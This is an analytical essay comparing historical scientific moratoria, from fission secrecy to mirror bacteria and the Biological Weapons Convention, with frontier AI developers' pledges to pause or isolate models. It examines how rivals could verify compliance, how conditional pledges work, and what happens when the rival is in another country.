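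In early 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the results for weeks before destroying them. A rumour spread, a reporter began asking about it, and the university investigated. The group published an insulin paper in *Science*, having finished the work only three weeks after the NIH certified the carrier named in the paper. That speed led some people to suspect later that the paper misdescribed the experiment. Publication can therefore expose a breach, but authors may be able to hide one by giving a false account of their work.

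Private companies behaved better than many people had feared. The NIH could impose its rules only on laboratories that took its money, but Grace finds that companies apparently always followed them, and more carefully than most universities did. She attributes this to social pressure, companies' own incentives and their larger safety budgets. Boyer had founded Genentech to make drugs from cloned genes, and according to Yi, he decided to build an artificial insulin gene partly because the rules on natural DNA were so burdensome. This legally avoided those rules and gave Genentech an advantage.

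### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it doesn't spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. The pause covered experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and any work with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The researchers extended it several times and ended it after a year.

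As in 1974, an outsider who suspected a breach would mostly have had to wait for somebody to publish. In 2013 a Chinese team reported that it had made 127 hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus. According to CIDRAP's news report on the paper, the researchers said they had done all the experiments before the moratorium began. Readers could learn from the paper which experiments the team had done, but they had to trust the team about the dates.

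The signatories also decided when the pause should end. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quotes the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. Fouchier expected to restart his work that wasn't US-funded within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government to settle its funding rules. Funders could therefore stop work that the researchers' own agreement no longer covered. In October 2014 the government paused its funding for a wider range of such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses.

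### Gene-edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make heritable changes in people until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. The scientists who had called for restraint earlier that year cited Asilomar as a precedent, and *Trust in Science* notes that some of them had also been involved in the 1970s. But nobody signed up to a pause in 2015, and nobody had the job of deciding when the conditions were met.

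He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the father had HIV and edited their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans, but none went public. The Associated Press later reported that one of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and replied that he would rather not be kept informed. The journalist Antonio Regalado broke the story in November after finding documents for the trial in a Chinese public register. He Jiankui was already preparing to announce the births, and defended his work at a summit in Hong Kong three days later.

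He presented his work as ethical rather than admit that he had broken the consensus, and he had drafted his own ethical principles that permitted it. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

The consensus had lasted less than three years, and a large part of the reason it failed was that he wanted to be first and to be famous for it. But the same wish meant he couldn't keep the breach secret for long. Private companies may be a harder test of whether a moratorium can hold. Since 2025 some have raised money to study embryo editing, and a company that sells its services to parents needs academic journals much less than an ambitious professor does.

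### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which have evolved to recognise the usual ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections on a huge scale. They asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They estimated that building one was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

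At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists largely agreed that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about which earlier steps to rule out. One disputed step was making a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a mirror cell build its own proteins. Work on these earlier steps has commercial value because mirror-image molecules may make long-lasting drugs.

No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium on mirror bacteria, but none could have built one yet. The temptation will come when a few laboratories are close, as happened with fission. Still, the scientists behind the moratorium started early, before anyone's career or company depended on the forbidden result. Szilard worried in 1935 about acting too late, writing that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

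### A treaty without inspectors

Governments have also relied on unpoliced bans, with far more at stake. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the convention has 188 member states and no provisions for verification. It calls the convention a remarkable achievement, noting no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since.

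The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

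Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, gave the United States more details after moving there in 1992, and that year Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, but about fifteen years passed before anyone with direct knowledge talked to the other side. They had good reason to fear speaking out, and many knew only their own part of the work. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991. If a state cannot check whether its rival is keeping a promise, it may assume the rival is cheating and break the promise itself.

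### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who had to agree | Cost of waiting | End date | Need to publish to profit | Leverage of funders and journals | Shared belief in the danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Being first, and funding | None | Yes | Some editors willing to help | Weak | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories | Lower, because papers kept their dates | None | Yes | Strong: editors controlled printing | Strong, because of the war | Held |
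| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories worldwide | About seven months on a few experiments | A conference | Yes | Strong | Wide but disputed | Held |
| Bird flu | 39 researchers | A year of follow-up work | 60 days, then extended | Yes | Strong | Disputed | Held |
| Gene-edited babies | Any capable laboratory | Fame | None | Yes, for fame | Weak over private money | Wide, with vague conditions | Broken in 2018 |
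| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | Small so far | None | Mostly | Potentially strong | Strong | Not yet tested |
| Biological weapons | Most of the world's states | A feared military disadvantage | None | No | None | Strong, but so was distrust | Broken in secret |

A small group was not enough, since the fission pact failed in 1939 with only a handful of laboratories. The secrecy of 1940 held without an end date, but having one probably helped in 1974 and 2012. It is easier to agree to 60 days than to an indefinite halt, and a researcher who has already stopped may find it awkward to be the first to restart.

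The need to publish seems to affect how long a breach stays hidden more than whether it happens. He Jiankui wanted recognition, and his work became public within weeks of the births. The Soviet Union had no reason to announce its weapons program and kept it secret for most of two decades. The need to publish can also make a pact harder to agree on, because it creates the race to be first that worried Joliot.

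The agreements that held had the backing of editors or funders and required little of scientists. Those two conditions appear together so often that the cases can't show which mattered more. The two attempts to keep fission secret come closest to a controlled comparison, since many of the same people tried to protect the same secret a year apart. But the second attempt involved fewer countries, and the war, the role of editors and the protection of priority had also changed. Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and these seven are the famous ones. Scientists must have proposed many other pauses that nobody joined, and any breach that stayed secret would be missing from the table.

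### Did the scientists who paused give up much?

There is a good case that even the moratoria that seemed to hold stopped little research. Berg had shelved his own experiment three years before his letter calling for a moratorium. Grace reports that the organisers kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and most of the field could carry on. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their most important experiments before their pause began, and both published them in full while it lasted.

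The pause was harder on some scientists. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments he had under way in 1974. A year is also a long time for a young researcher who needs results to find a job. Szilard recognized this problem in 1940, when he suggested paying physicists who were not yet established to compensate them for not publishing.

Self-interest also favoured restraint. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that biologists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". On the last evening at Asilomar, a law professor alarmed many of his listeners by describing how scientists might be liable if their work harmed anyone. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' talks strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The pause may therefore be better evidence that the threat of outside control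 can work than that scientists are willing to make sacrifices.

The danger in the recombinant DNA case also turned out to be slight, so the pause never had to withstand a real disaster. Grace thinks it is unclear whether the scientists would have stopped a large part of their research if the danger had looked serious. She reports that several of them noticed that they and their colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Robert Pollack, who first objected to Berg's plan, said he would probably have explained away his own concerns if his work had been at stake.

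### How frontier AI compares

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It argued that "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects", citing examples such as research on making viruses more dangerous and heritable changes to human genes. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer agreed to stop. Elon Musk signed, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

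Some conditions now favour a moratorium on AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, probably fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI, whereas eminent biologists had led the efforts at Asilomar. That is no longer true, since more than a thousand staff of the leading developers and several of their chief executives have called for ways to slow down. Even so, the bias that Grace describes is still easy to recognise. Anthropic defended dropping its pledge to pause by pointing to less careful competitors, who presumably don't consider themselves less careful.

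Frontier AI developers have far more to lose by waiting than physicists did in 1939. The physicists risked losing credit for a discovery and perhaps a grant, while a developer that stops for six months may lose billions of dollars in sales. Grace reports that the British astronomer Martin Rees suspects an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. The race for insulin partly supports him, but the companies' good record on the NIH rules shows that commercial firms can keep to rules when the cost is modest and they expect regulation if they don't.

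AI developers also have no equivalent of the NIH or the *Physical Review*. They raise money from investors and customers who mostly want the next model sooner. Chip makers and data centre owners could in principle refuse to supply a developer that broke its pledge, as Breit's editors could refuse to print a paper, but they earn more when developers build more.

The largest difference is secrecy. A biologist has to publish to benefit from a forbidden experiment, and even Stanford's patent would eventually make its method public. Company A can sell a model for years without revealing how it trained it or where it ran. If it uses the model only to speed up its own research, it may not have to disclose anything. So its position on a promise about internal containment is closer to Biopreparat's than to Berg's. But it has much less power than the Soviet state to frighten the people who know its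 secrets, and its engineers can change jobs without defecting.

Companies can check each other's promises about releases. If Company A promised not to sell a certain kind of model until an agreed date, Company B would see a breach on launch day, much as Szilard's colleagues saw Joliot's paper in *Nature*. A shared pause on releases could borrow several features of the agreements that held, such as a short term, a list of what it covers and a meeting to decide what comes next. But it would leave each company free to keep training and using its strongest models in private.

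## Do these mechanisms reassure a rival, or only punish afterwards?

A mechanism can make a developer keep its pledge without giving a rival any reason to believe that it does. Suppose Company A's head of security would resign rather than let an unreleased model leave isolation, and her bosses know it. That may keep Company A to its pledge for years, but it doesn't reassure Company B, which has never heard of her and has to decide now whether to isolate its own models.

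### What Company B learns, and when

| Mechanism | What Company B can know beforehand | What it learns about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Roughly how much business Company A could lose | Nothing until somebody exposes the breach |
| Staff who object or refuse | Very little | Nothing, unless they also resign in public |
| Staff who talk to outsiders | Roughly how many people would know | The breach itself, often months later |
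| Boards and trusts | The published rules on who must consent | Usually nothing, since boards meet in private |
| Laws against false statements | What Company A has put in writing, and the maximum fine | What investigators publish, usually after visible damage |
| Securities law | What the prospectus states as fact | What shareholders allege, usually after the price has fallen |

Company B can learn a good deal about Company A's incentives in advance, but it finds out late what Company A has done. OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power took ten months to reach the press. California sued OpenAI four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick for a lawsuit.

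News of a broken pledge may come too late to help a competitor. If dropping the isolation saves Company A two weeks on each model, and it trains six models before an engineer reveals this, Company B will be twelve weeks behind even if it drops its own isolation the next morning. A fine on Company A wouldn't close the gap, because the money goes to the state.

Company B can learn much sooner from the wording of a pledge. If Company A states in a prospectus that its strongest models run only in isolation, its lawyers have probably checked the claim, which nobody can assume of a blog post. Some internet companies already publish a regular statement that they have received no secret government order, so that removing it warns their users. Company A could similarly declare every quarter, in a document that investors could sue over, that the isolation had held. If that sentence were missing, Company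 B would notice within three months. But a cautious lawyer would advise Company A never to start, because stopping would alarm everyone.

### A year without a leak

A year without an exposed breach also gives a rival some reassurance. Suppose Company B starts out 60% confident that Company A keeps its pledge, and no breach surfaces for a year. Of 100 companies in Company A's position, 60 would comply and 40 wouldn't. If a breach has a 33% chance of surfacing within a year, about 13 of the 40 would be exposed and 27 would remain hidden. Of the 87 companies with clean records, 60 are complying, so Company B's confidence rises to 69%.

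If a breach has a 98% chance of surfacing, as with the 200 witnesses in the earlier example of leaks, fewer than one of the 40 breaches is still hidden after a quiet year, and Company B's confidence that Company A kept its pledge rises from 60% to 99%. If the chance is only 4%, as with the 20 hand-picked witnesses who rarely talk, confidence rises only to 61%, and Company B has learned almost nothing from the quiet year. Company B should therefore care how many people at Company A could see a breach.

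Whether 69% is enough depends on how much Company B would lose by being the only careful developer. In the earlier stag hunt, the game in which each developer wants to do whatever the other does, the payoff for that was 1, and Company B keeps its pledge if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will do the same. If being the only careful developer would be ruinous, with a payoff of −2, Company B needs to be more than 80% confident. One quiet year wouldn't be enough, but three would raise its confidence to 83%.

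These calculations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because Company B doesn't know the chance of exposure and staff may be silent out of fear. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, its rivals had reason to give less weight to the silence of those who remained.

A year without leaks also gives a rival little assurance about the past month. If a breach has a 33% chance of being exposed within a year, one that began a month ago has only about a 3% chance of having surfaced. A leak may describe something Company A has already stopped doing, or leave out something worse that it has just begun.

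False alarms are the other difficulty. If an honest company has a 5% chance each year of facing a false but believable report of a breach, 3 of the 60 honest companies would face one, alongside the 13 guilty companies that leaks expose. A report would cut Company B's confidence that its rival is honest from 60% to 19%. Company B would then drop its isolation, and about one time in five it would be racing a company that had kept its word.

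A more trusting rival can make the same mistake. If Company B starts out 90% confident that Company A is keeping its pledge, the report leaves it 58% confident, so the report is more likely false than true. But a developer that needs 80% confidence to keep its own pledge would still break it. Company A would have trouble proving the report false, because no tour of its data centres can rule out a copy of the model somewhere else. Joliot made a similar mistake over an American press release in 1939.

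### Promises that depend on a rival

Company A might instead promise to isolate its models only while Company B does the same. This spares Company A the worst outcome, being the only careful developer, so it may be willing to promise more. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published conditional pledges of this kind.

Anthropic adopted its conditional pledges in February, when it gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In a third, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is better than its own and could be adopted at similar cost, though this would not necessarily mean delaying a model in the meantime.

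OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the most striking promise, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival project under certain conditions. The charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Pledge | Condition | What follows | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | No duty to delay |
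| Anthropic, among careful rivals | "Strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying as needed | No duty to delay |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its own requirements | Requirements stay |
| OpenAI's charter | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist | Keep competing |

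The last column matters most, because uncertainty is normal. Anthropic concedes that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to know whether a scenario applies, and that it will have to use its judgement. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But its promises to delay lapse if a single close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. If it were 90% sure that each of five rivals was careful, and those probabilities were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were. The promises therefore require least of Anthropic in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the public would most want a developer to slow down. Anthropic answers that slowing down alone would give careless developers the lead.

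In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a system without "comparable" ones. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, but it is better designed than it looks. Everyone can see a release, and the existing safeguards stay in place until one triggers the clause. Before loosening anything, OpenAI says it would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Any loosening should therefore happen openly. But outsiders can't easily see whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and OpenAI judges that itself.

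The charter leaves even more to OpenAI's judgement. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival is close or shares its values. OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the promise.

Suppose that Companies A and B each promise to isolate their models unless the other stops. In January, Company A hears that one of Company B's models reached the internet, and it relaxes its own rules. In March, one of Company A's engineers accidentally reveals this, and Company B relaxes its rules too. Company B says Company A relaxed first, and Company A cites the January incident. That incident may have been an approved test or an accident, or it may never have happened. Both companies have now abandoned isolation, each can say it kept its promise, and no outsider can tell which is right.

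A shop that promises to match its competitors' prices can check them, because the customer brings in the advertisement. Conditional pledges work when the condition is as easy to verify, such as a product launch, or when both sides accept the same referee. Anthropic's clauses at least give rivals a reason to make their precautions visible, since Anthropic must match only those it has evidence of. A developer may not need such a clause to loosen its rules. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

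### Pacing the frontier

Much of the industry now wants such a referee. In the July statement "Pacing the Frontier", staff of the leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for an international effort, backed by the US government, to build the tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they asked for the option to slow down later, not for a change of speed now.

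Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. By a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Semafor reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, arguing that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions".

In September the chief executives went further. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Berkowitz (2026) describes his plan in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, whatever its rivals did, and asked those rivals to do the same. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman agreed within hours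 and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company rents data centres to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the plan a way to concentrate power with Anthropic.

These proposals differ, though people often speak of them as one. New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging the developers to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability are developed within a jurisdiction, which would require regulation. One OpenAI signatory pointed out that a deal among the companies alone may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

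On 23 September Altman addressed the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. The reported proposals did not include a treaty to slow development. He said that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals did.

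Company B would learn little from that assurance. OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model, then released it in early September. Outsiders can't tell how much that delayed the release. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that both companies had released new models since their calls to pace the frontier. The promise of evaluators is worth more to a rival, because an evaluator with an employee's access could notice a model on the wrong cluster. But that promise reassures Company B only if the evaluator is free to report what they find.

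### Rivals in other countries

The discussion so far applies when Company A and Company B are in the same country. If Company B is in Beijing, neither company can rely on most of the legal mechanisms to hold the other to its pledge.

American law does little to help an American developer learn whether a Chinese one keeps its promises. Since *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the main US securities fraud rule has covered only shares listed on American exchanges or bought in the United States. Zhipu AI is listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek is privately owned. Alibaba's shares do trade in New York, so its statements to investors carry some legal risk. But Chinese law forbids companies to give foreign courts or regulators data stored in China without government approval, so American lawyers would struggle to prove that a claim about containment was false. Hong Kong's own laws against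 misleading investors may deter Zhipu, but an American rival can do little to get them enforced.

A Chinese developer has similar difficulty with an American one. It could in principle sue Company A for false advertising, but it would have to show lost sales, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Even if the case went ahead, the judge would probably keep Company A's logs confidential. The Chinese company can read Anthropic's prospectus and California's complaint against OpenAI as easily as anyone else, but it may doubt that an American government that regards AI as a contest with China would punish an American company for lying about its restraint. US securities law also lets federal agencies excuse companies from its record-keeping rules in national security matters.

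These mechanisms are even weaker against a state project. It has no shareholders or customers to lose, its secrecy has the force of law, and staff who talk may go to prison. This would apply equally to a classified American or Chinese programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed hidden for most of two decades.

"We can't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A day before Altman spoke, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads Anthropic's proposal for a pause as workable only if the United States and China both take part, under effective verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments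 to use their existing dialogue on AI to prepare ways of verifying each other's conduct. Until they do, an American developer can be fairly well reassured about its American rivals and still feel that it must race Chinese ones.

### When partial assurance is enough

Partial assurance is most useful if developers would rather all be careful together and mainly fear being careful alone. Company B then needs only enough confidence in its rival to cross a threshold, and a small increase can be enough. Suppose B is 45% confident that its rival is keeping its pledge, and a violation would have a 33% chance of being exposed within a year. A year with no exposure raises B's confidence to 55%, which is enough to change its decision in the stag hunt with the milder payoffs.

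Weak sources of evidence also add up. For example, if staff, an auditor and the press each had an independent 15% chance of exposing a breach, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them would expose it. A smaller promise lowers the threshold, because a developer that agrees to wait two weeks and turns out to be the only one waiting has lost only two weeks.

Public evidence reassures rivals more than private evidence does. Company B fears, among other things, that Company A will break its pledge out of fear of Company B. If an auditor privately assures Company B that Company A complies, Company A doesn't know that Company B has been reassured. If auditors publish findings on both companies, each also knows that the other has less reason to panic. Six companies promised the White House that they would use external auditors, who could publish such findings.

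Whether developers have these preferences is uncertain. The July statement and the September declarations suggest that they do, but signing required little sacrifice. A developer that mainly feared being the only one to hold back should welcome rules that bind everyone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI may have had good objections to those bills. But mandatory audits would have given it evidence about its rivals that it can't get any other way, and a company in a stag hunt should badly want that evidence.
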